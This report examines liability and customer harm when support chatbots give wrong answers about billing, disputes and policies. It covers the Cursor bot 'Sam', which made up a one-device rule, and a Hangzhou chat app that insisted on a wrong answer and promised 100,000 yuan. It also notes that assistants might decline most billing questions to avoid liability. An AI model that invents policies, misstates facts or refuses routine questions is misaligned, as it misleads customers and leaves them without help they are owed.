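Neither regulation mentions chatbots, so the answer depends on their general rules about notice.

| | Regulation Z (credit cards) | Regulation E (electronic transfers) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of notice | Written | Oral or written |
| Where to send it | The address the issuer has disclosed | Any channel, unless the bank has named a phone number or address |
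| Does a chat message count? | Yes, if the issuer has stated that it accepts notices that way | Probably, unless the bank has named another channel |
| If the customer uses another channel | The notice may be invalid | The bank needs reasonable procedures to redirect the customer |

A credit card customer could therefore explain a billing error fully to a chatbot on day 20, get the reply "I've opened a dispute for you", and still not have given valid notice by day 61.

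Regulation E is more forgiving because customers can give notice orally or in writing, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. A bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days of an oral notice, but it has to start investigating promptly without waiting for it. However, if a chatbot gives the customer the wrong address and the confirmation arrives after the 10 business days, the bank need not credit the account temporarily while it investigates.

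The customer's wording also affects whether the error procedure under Regulation E starts. Asking "Did my $80 payment go through?" does not start it, because the customer has not claimed that anything is wrong, but saying "You took my $80 twice" can. A good human agent would ask which the customer means, and an assistant needs to do the same.

Customers can also give up a dispute more easily than they can start one. Under Regulation Z, a customer who decides there was no error may withdraw the notice orally, electronically or in writing. If a customer has sent a proper letter about the missing chair and an assistant then wrongly says the $240 was for something else, the customer could withdraw the dispute in that same chat, even if the issuer doesn't accept dispute notices there. Regulation E lets a customer raise a withdrawn claim again, but usually only within the original 60 days.

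### Cursor's invented one-device rule

In April 2025, people using the coding tool Cursor found that switching between devices logged them out. When one of them asked customer support why, an AI support bot named "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. The company had no such rule.

The customer posted about the reply on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and the story spread quickly among software developers. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users cancelled subscriptions and complained that the company had not told them Sam was a bot. Nobody has published a count of the cancellations.

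Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, replied on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy," according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. He apologised, told customers they could use Cursor on several machines and said the company was checking whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Cursor traced the logouts to a timing bug on slow connections and fixed it. The company also announced refunds for affected users and began labelling support replies written by AI.

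A customer who knows about a bug will probably wait for a fix, but one who is told the problem is a deliberate rule may reasonably cancel or pay for a second subscription. The false explanation therefore made a minor bug more expensive for both customers and Cursor.

Customers found the error within days because Cursor's users are developers who discuss problems in public. A wrong answer about one person's refund is much less likely to attract a co-founder's attention. Unhelpful answers can also drive customers away. Another Cursor user told Goldman that she stopped using part of the product after support sent her the same canned reply several times. She thought AI had probably written it.

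### Missed rent payments at Bilt

Bilt, a US financial technology company, offers a credit card with rewards for paying rent. In February 2026 it moved its cards from Wells Fargo to a new partner, Column. Over the following weeks, customers reported that Bilt had taken rent or mortgage money from their bank accounts but delivered it late or not at all. Wimbish (2026) reports that some had to pay twice and were charged late fees. One Reddit user wrote that Bilt had charged about three months' rent in a week.

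Jason Mikula writes in *Bilt Users Revolt Over Rocky Transition* that the accounts Bilt used to hold and forward housing payments may have been partly to blame for these failures. No published report suggests that a chatbot caused them. When customers contacted support to find out where their money was, Bilt sent most of them to an AI chatbot first, and those who asked for a person complained of waiting for days or getting no response.

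Most of the complaints about Bilt's chatbot concern unhelpful answers. Protect Borrowers' *Bilt's Embrace of Agentic AI to Provide Customer Service Highlights Emerging Risks* (2026) includes the account of Christina, a law student in Boston, who said that Bilt charged her immediately but paid her rent almost a week late. A text bot told her that support was too busy and that she should send an email, which got a generic automated reply. Her rent would have been late whatever the bot wrote, but a useful answer could have told her whether to pay her landlord separately or how early to pay the next month.

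Some customers also complained to the CFPB that Bilt's AI support gave information that was "completely wrong", according to Truthdig's *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?*, a reprint of a ProPublica investigation. The article does not include the wrong answers, so it is unclear whether they concerned payments, card benefits or something else, or whether anyone lost money by relying on them.

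The complaints cannot show how common either problem was. Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group, used AI tools to find public reviews on WalletHub, Trustpilot and the Better Business Bureau's site, and attached a sample of more than 75 to its letter to the CFPB. The letter, *Risk-based Supervision of Bilt Technologies, Inc.* (2026), also draws on Reddit and X posts and on Mikula's article, which relied heavily on social media too. People with a missing rent payment are far more likely to post than people whose rent arrived. The accounts also overlap, so several similar reports may come from a few customers.

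Bilt's chief executive, Ankur Jain, accepted part of the criticism in March. He wrote in Bilt's *Annual CEO Letter* that response times "went up" and that support had fallen short of the company's standard, adding, "That's on us." Payments Dive reported that Bilt, in a later statement to the press, blamed unexpectedly high demand for "gaps in service" and said it had resolved all outstanding issues from the transition.

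In a letter of 27 May (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that complaints to the CFPB about Bilt had risen by 1,300% in February. She asked for the number and value of rent and mortgage payments that Bilt had delayed, returned or failed to deliver in each month from November 2025 to April 2026. She also asked what had caused the failures and how Bilt had fixed each one.

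On customer service, she asked how many requests the chatbot had resolved, how many it had passed to a person, how long customers had waited for that person and how satisfied they were. The answers would show whether customers could get help, but not how many received false information.

The CFPB responded on 2 June without opening an enforcement case. It said Bilt had contacted customers who might have been affected and offered to repay overdraft fees, late fees and charges for insufficient funds. Bilt would repay more than 500 newly identified customers by 4 June. The statement doesn't mention the chatbot. The repayments covered fees, not the hours customers spent trying to reach someone. Bilt declined to tell Payments Dive how many customers it would repay in total.

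About two months later, nearly 1,900 Bilt customers received mistaken debt collection notices, Truthdig reports. Bilt said the problem concerned an older version of its card, and there is no sign that a chatbot caused it. One customer's credit score fell 50 points in a day before recovering. A customer service agent told him to contact Wells Fargo, but after he posted on Reddit, Bilt blamed a different banking partner. If that agent was a person, this is an example of human service giving the wrong explanation.

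Bilt's newer AI "concierge" can make housing payments for customers. Bilt warns on its help page that the concierge may make mistakes. It advises customers to rephrase the question or request a support specialist if an answer doesn't look right, which helps only those who suspect a mistake.

### Lost trust

Three researchers, led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest, published a study in August 2026 of how shoppers react to wrong AI advice. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the researchers first interviewed 25 people in 15 European countries who had encountered incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then ran an experiment with 590 English-speaking consumers from the same countries. Each participant read about an assistant that recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information, and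 some also saw a notice about how the system worked.

Participants who read the invented recommendation scored an average of 4.48 on a measure of how far the service fell short of their expectations, compared with 2.18 for the others. The higher they scored, the more they doubted the assistant's competence and the more their trust in it fell. Those whose trust fell more were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more inclined to criticise it to others. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

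The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice disappoints people, because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random. The later steps are less certain, since people whose trust fell may have differed from the rest in other ways. The researchers also recruited volunteers online and asked them only what they would do. People might react more strongly to losing $10 of their own money than to a story about headphones.

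The notice did not significantly reduce the disappointment. In the interviews, people generally preferred having the underlying problem fixed to getting an apology. This suggests that Cursor's labels on AI replies will do less to restore trust than its bug fix did, though the study did not compare such remedies.

In experiments on travel advice, *AI hallucinations in tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) found that people's willingness to follow a recommendation fell further when an AI error had caused harm than when it had not.

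Customers stop trusting an assistant only when they discover its mistake, and those who catch a wrong answer about a refund before giving up on it lose no money. Someone who wrongly believes that a refund is unavailable may lose $80 and remain happy with the assistant. Surveys of trust or satisfaction therefore tend to miss the customers who lost the most. Some loss of trust is useful if it leads people to check a large payment, but it wastes their time when they wait half an hour for a person to confirm a due date that the assistant had right.

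### How often human agents are wrong

Companies rarely publish how often their human agents misstate a fee or a deadline. The best direct comparison is still T-Tech's week-long trial, which found no significant difference in correctness between human agents and an AI system. Operators still approved the AI system's riskier steps, so the trial partly compared people working with and without AI.

T-Tech found unsupported claims in operators' old replies, but these don't show how often the operators were wrong, because an operator could have been right about something the assistant couldn't look up.

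An error rate from another field would be only a rough guide. Tax and benefits questions often depend on several facts about a person's life, so staff who get one in ten of them wrong might almost never misstate a $10 late fee. The definition of an error also matters. Comparing T-Tech's count of all the assistant's errors with a company's count of serious human mistakes would make the assistant look far worse than it is.

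To compare a chatbot with human service fairly, a company could have testers with scripted accounts ask the chatbot and the phone line about the same bill. Graders would then mark the transcripts without knowing which service each came from. The company would also have to record how long each answer took and how many callers gave up before reaching an agent, because those callers get no help however accurate the agents are.

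### One repeated error and many scattered ones

An assistant and a team of people can have the same average error rate and still expose customers to quite different risks. Suppose 10,000 customers ask about late fees in a month, and 100 human agents answer 100 of them each. Each agent independently has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the 5 p.m. cut-off, and any agent who does misleads everyone who asks. On average, two agents misunderstand it and 200 customers get a wrong answer. There is about a 13% chance that no agent misunderstands it, and less than a 1% chance that more than 600 customers get a wrong answer.

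Suppose one assistant answers all 10,000, and there is a 2% chance that it has the rule wrong. The average is still 200 wrong answers, but there is a 98% chance that none are wrong and a 2% chance that all 10,000 are.

If a wrong answer is about a $10 fee, the company could repay everyone, and it would matter little to customers whether the mistake came from a chatbot or from human agents. If it is about a legal deadline, a bad outcome is much worse with a chatbot. Thousands of people might lose the right to dispute a charge before anyone noticed the error, and they would all complain at about the same time, when the company had too few staff to help them.

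Second opinions are also more useful from human agents. A customer who doubts an answer can call again and will probably reach a different agent, who has a 98% chance of knowing the rule. Asking the assistant again is much less useful if it reads the same incomplete page each time.

Real services fall between these extremes. Human agents make the same mistake if they learned the rule from the same training or help page, and an assistant's answers vary with the customer's wording. An error repeated to many customers is also easier to find and correct than one made by only a few agents. Two agents who misunderstand a rule might mislead callers for years unless the company records their calls and reviews them.

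### When a quick answer is worth the risk

The cost of waiting depends on how close the deadline is. Let *r* be the share of customers who get an answer in time, *e* the share of those answers that are wrong, *h* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *u* the average loss of a customer who gets no answer. The average loss per customer is then

(1 − *r*) × *u* + *r* × *e* × *h*.

The figures in the next table are invented. In both cases, 1,000 customers ask a question, and the assistant is wrong 2% of the time and human agents 1% of the time. In the late-fee case, the deadline is an hour away, 20% of callers fail to reach an agent before it, and half of those pay the $10 fee. In the dispute case, customers have weeks, so everyone who waits gets an answer, but each wrong answer costs $240.

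| | Assistant | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Late fee, one hour left | $200 | $1,080 |
| $240 dispute, weeks left | $4,800 | $2,400 |

In the late-fee case, human agents are wrong half as often as the chatbot, but customers lose more than five times as much with human service because some customers don't reach an agent. In the dispute case, the more accurate service saves customers $2,400.

If each of the 1,000 customers waits half an hour for an agent, together they wait 500 hours to save $2,400, or $4.80 an hour. Many people value their time more highly than that. But half an hour is a small loss for each person, while some of the ten extra customers who would lose $240 each by using the assistant may be unable to pay their rent. Scheduled callbacks would remove most of the waiting. If the assistant were wrong 5% of the time instead of 2%, waiting would save $9,600, or $19.20 an hour,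 and the case for a human agent would be much stronger.

### Missing figures

Companies seldom publish the numbers needed for this formula. A company can estimate *e* by grading a sample of answers, but *h* depends on what customers did next. Many people who read a wrong date will have paid early anyway. To find the others, the company has to follow customers' accounts until the next bill, or for months if the answer concerned a dispute.

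Losses outside the company's records are harder to count. A landlord's late fee appears in the landlord's records, not the company's, and a customer who gives up on a refund leaves no record that one was owed. Public accounts of harm therefore overrepresent errors that customers noticed and were angry enough to post about.

Complaint databases could help if they recorded whether the customer dealt with a person or software, and whether the answer was false or merely useless. Researchers now usually have to work this out from the customer's own description. This is becoming harder for complaints to the CFPB, which has announced that its public database will no longer include those descriptions, Truthdig reports.

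## Who pays when the assistant is wrong

Most companies can repay a $10 late fee in minutes if they accept that their chatbot caused it. If a company refuses, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the company is responsible for what its chatbot wrote. The few decisions on companies' own support chatbots have gone against the companies. These decisions may not make companies more careful, because hardly anyone will go to court over $10.

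### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. However, the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel.

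Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. An employee said the discounted fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee explained when to apply. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and offered a C$200 coupon instead.

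Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was responsible for its replies just as it was for the site's pages. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other.

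Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal claim. Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and suffer a loss as a result. A customer has to show that each of five things is more likely than not to be true. The last column shows how they apply to the $80 bill if the customer asks at 1 p.m. Pacific on 18 March, an hour before the cut-off.

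| What the customer must prove | Moffatt | Customer told at 1 p.m. that "your grace period runs through today" |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, as a business serving a consumer | Probably, for the same reason |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The linked page contradicted it | It left out the 2 p.m. Pacific cut-off |
| The company was careless | It did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Its late-payments page also omits the cut-off |
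| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot | Probably, unless a clear warning appeared |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare | $10, if the customer would otherwise have paid by 2 p.m. |

The customer who first asks at 3 p.m. Pacific would lose on the final point, because a correct answer would not have saved them the $10. Damages are meant only to put customers where they would have been without the false statement.

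Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price of the tickets and their price at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The decision contains two addition errors. It gives the total ticket price as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and the discounted outbound flight as C$474.23 instead of C$464.23. Each error reduced the award by C$10, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

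The ruling does not bind other courts. Business Law Today notes that it is "not a court decision". In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the South African lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) find it instructive but know of no reported South African case on the same question. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools.

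PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the Air Canada chatbot's answer as an AI invention, but it may well have been a badly written scripted reply. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The difference could matter in a later case, because a company whose language model makes one rare mistake after thorough testing has a better defence against a charge of carelessness than one that left a false scripted reply in place.

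### Later rulings

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ordered a beauty clinic to stop claiming that its managing directors, two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were medical specialists. The clinic's chatbot, which answered customers' questions and booked appointments, had made the false claims in April 2025. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment.

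The clinic argued that the chatbot acted autonomously and that an outside firm had trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such claim. The judges replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. As evidence, they noted that after a warning letter from the association, the clinic had switched the chatbot off and then added an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false answers. They said the clinic could reasonably have added these safeguards before launch, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

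Customers are just as certain to ask a billing assistant about late fees, so the same reasoning would probably apply if it misstated a fee or grace period. That reasoning is less convincing for errors involving an unusual combination of rules that nobody thought to test. The judges left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with leading questions. The decision was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

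A Munich court also held a company responsible for its AI's words that month, in a case about search. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes the court's interim injunction against Google, whose AI summaries had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. The ruling is a weaker guide to billing disputes because the injured party was the subject of the answer, not a customer who had relied on it.

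The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in December 2025, finding the provider of a general-purpose chat app not liable for a wrong answer. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the app gave a user wrong information about a university campus and insisted that it was right. The app then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

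The court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that the provider was liable only if at fault. It found no fault, because the provider had warned users about errors and applied the industry's usual safeguards. The user had also suffered no actual loss. Liang describes the Chinese approach as "pragmatic on accuracy" in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

This reasoning would probably give less protection to a company whose billing assistant is wrong. The judges stressed that a general app receives unpredictable questions on every subject, so its provider cannot check each answer. A billing assistant answers questions about the company's own fees and deadlines, which nobody is better placed to know than the company.

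No US court appears to have decided a similar case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The law firm suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point towards strict liability in practice, where companies pay whether or not they were careless. Moffatt gives this some support, because Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without discussing how Air Canada had tested its chatbot. But Air Canada seems to have offered no evidence of testing, and a company with good records might fare better.

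### Disclaimers, contract terms and arbitration

Many companies put a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" beside the chat window. The Hamm clinic argued that people know this anyway and check what a chatbot tells them. The judges disagreed, finding that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than humans. They added that the clinic would hardly have put a chatbot on its site if customers distrusted it. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers. In Hangzhou, however, prominent notices helped the provider win.

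A general notice telling customers to check the assistant's answers is a poor defence for a company whose help page leaves out the same rule as its assistant, because a customer who checked the page would only become surer of the wrong answer. A notice that payments made after 5 p.m. Eastern count as made the next business day would protect the company much better, mainly because it would tell the customer the rule.

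Contract terms may be a stronger defence. A company might write that only its published fee schedule counts, whatever a chatbot or employee tells a customer. Moffatt does not settle whether such a term works, because Air Canada relied on its tariff, which contains its contract terms, but never submitted the relevant part. One participant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), an email discussion among law scholars, wondered whether an entire-agreement clause, which limits a deal to its written terms, would be enforceable against a Canadian consumer. Many countries let courts disregard contract terms that are unfair to consumers, so whether a term protects the company will depend on its wording and on local law.

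US companies often require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which began with a couple's complaint about $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free, the US Supreme Court upheld such a clause despite California law against it. For small billing errors, the ban on class actions matters more than having an arbitrator decide the dispute instead of a judge. If a wrong answer costs 100,000 customers $10 each, a lawyer might take a joint claim for $1 million but won't take a single claim for $10. Many arbitration clauses still allow a claim in small-claims court, but customers then have to do the work themselves, as Moffatt did.

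### When a chatbot makes a promise

A customer may also argue that the chatbot's promise bound the company. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who bargained with a chatbot until it offered an 80% discount and generated a code for it. The business had never authorised the chatbot to give discounts. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

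The article considers whether the doctrine of apparent authority could apply. Under this doctrine, a company can be bound by a deal made by someone who had no permission to make it, if the company's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that person did. An 80% discount is hard to believe, but a promise to waive a $10 late fee is much more credible because support agents routinely waive such fees.

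This route could help the customer who asks at 3 p.m. Pacific. If the assistant writes, "Pay now and we'll waive the fee," the claim is for what the company promised, so the customer does not need to show that the company was careless or that a correct answer would have saved the money. But in common-law countries a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return, and paying a bill that is already due may not count. Courts sometimes make an exception for people who relied on the promise.

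Agency law was written for people and firms, and the Hangzhou judges refused to treat the chat app as its provider's agent. But Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). This seems right for customer support, where the company would be responsible if an employee had typed the same words.

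### Consumer law and bans on blaming the AI

Consumer-protection law can apply to a misleading answer even if no customer proves a loss. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), guidance that covers customer support, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. They must answer accurately about prices, products and rights. If an agent ignores a shop's extended returns period when deciding on refunds, to use one of the CMA's examples, the business should correct the problem quickly. The CMA also expects someone with suitable experience to review conversations regularly.

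A business that breaks the consumer laws behind the CMA's guidance on AI agents can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance itself is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

The European Union has no equivalent guidance on wrong answers from support assistants. The Hamm judges applied German rules on misleading commercial practices, which they read in line with an EU directive. The law firm Bird & Bird applies the same directive to AI sales agents in *Retail & Consumer* and names hallucination as a particular risk. The European Commission did issue guidelines in July 2026 on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, according to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. Those guidelines concern disclosure,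 so a company can follow them even if its assistant gives customers the wrong deadlines.

Two US states have barred companies from blaming the AI. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking a consumer law cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement at issue. The ban applies only to laws that Utah's consumer protection division enforces, and the original 2024 version gave customers no right to sue under it, according to Mondaq's *Utah enacts AI-focused consumer protection bill*. Customers keep whatever claims they have under other laws.

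California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to all civil lawsuits. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had harms other than billing errors in mind. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm.

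The law firm Baker Botts describes AB 316's ban as narrow, and it changes little for billing disputes. It would stop a company from making an argument that failed for Air Canada even without the ban. The company can still argue that the customer would have paid late regardless, that it could not have foreseen the error or that its software supplier was partly to blame. The customer still needs a valid claim, such as negligent misrepresentation, and neither AB 1609 nor New York City's proposed rule would remove that requirement.

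### Insurance

A company can insure against some claims over a chatbot's wrong answers. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay legal costs and damages when an AI tool harms a third party by performing worse than expected. Such a policy could cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but it might not cover one that had misstated a billing cut-off since launch, because that chatbot's performance never fell.

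Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions make little difference to claims over a customer's late fee. Professional liability policies are more relevant because they cover financial losses from bad advice or service, and the US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for them.

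The loss from a small error would usually fall below the insurance deductible, the part of a loss that the company pays itself. Insurance is more likely to matter if an assistant gives thousands of customers the wrong deadline for disputing a charge. If 10,000 customers each lost $240, the total would be $2.4 million.

Insurance also weakens the insured company's incentive to be careful, since the insurer pays for the mistake. The insurer can restore some of that incentive by testing the assistant and charging a higher premium if it does badly, instead of charging a flat premium.

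### Whether liability makes companies careful

The case for making companies pay is that they can prevent errors far more cheaply than customers can. The company wrote the cut-off rule, chose the assistant and can test it, while the customer cannot see which documents the assistant uses. A company can also spread the cost of an occasional mistake over all its customers. If it has to pay for wrong answers, it has a financial reason to fix its help pages and test its assistant as long as this costs less than the errors.

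That works only if customers claim their money back. Suppose the missing cut-off costs 2,000 customers $10 each, or $20,000 in total, but only 5% of them notice the mistake, complain and get a refund. The company pays $1,000. Adding a sentence to the help page would still be worthwhile for the company, since it takes only a few minutes. But a $10,000 review that found such errors before customers did would prevent $20,000 in losses while saving the company only $1,000 in refunds, leaving it $9,000 worse off.

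More generally, if a share *q* of the total loss *L* leads to successful claims, the company pays

*q* × *L*

and has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. To make the company bear the full loss, each successful claim would have to cost it 1/*q* times what the customer lost. With *q* at 5%, that is $200 for a $10 fee. Ordinary damages cover only the customer's own loss.

Companies have other reasons to care about wrong answers. Complaints take staff time, and customers who discover a false answer may leave, as some of Cursor's did. Bad publicity can cost far more than the award. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, Sookman asks whether Air Canada would have been better off settling with Moffatt, though he adds that it may have tried. A quiet settlement would have avoided the publicity, but other companies would have learned nothing from the case.

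Even a strong claim can take a lot of effort. Moffatt had a screenshot, a written admission from the airline and a loss of several hundred dollars, and the decision still came about 15 months after the refund application. Few people would go through this for $10, and those who never find out that the assistant misled them cannot make a claim at all.

Both Air Canada and the German clinic responded to a complaint before any judge had ruled. The clinic switched off its chatbot immediately after the warning letter, and an Air Canada employee had noted the problem a year before the tribunal's decision. This suggests that companies act on specific errors once somebody points them out. Neither company had caught its own error, so these cases are poor evidence that fear of liability leads companies to look for errors beforehand.

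Raising the penalties could also backfire. A company that pays heavily for wrong answers but nothing for unhelpful ones may have its assistant decline most billing questions, which would send customers with an hour left to pay back to the phone queue. The Hangzhou judges similarly feared that strict liability would hold back innovation by providers.

Regulators and consumer associations can act without thousands of people each claiming $10. The German association won without finding any patient who had lost money. But it obtained only an order to stop and €260 in costs, and no customer received anything. Requiring the company to search past conversations and repay everyone affected would do more for customers and bring *q* much closer to 1. Regulators would need access to the company's logs to check that it had searched properly.

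The share of customers' total losses that companies repay would be the most useful figure for deciding whether fines or automatic repayment are needed. To estimate it, a regulator could take a random sample of billing conversations from several companies, trace which customers lost money because of a wrong answer, and record who complained, who was repaid and how long repayment took. If companies already repay most of the losses, ordinary liability and customer service are working, but a share as low as 5% would be a strong case for fines or automatic repayment.

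Repayment figures alone would not show whether a change in the law makes companies more careful. Researchers would need to compare error rates before and after the change, both at affected companies and at similar companies that were not affected. Insurers could report whether companies with better test results make fewer claims. Small-claims tribunals could record which disputes involve a chatbot, but their files would not include private settlements or fees that support agents refund.
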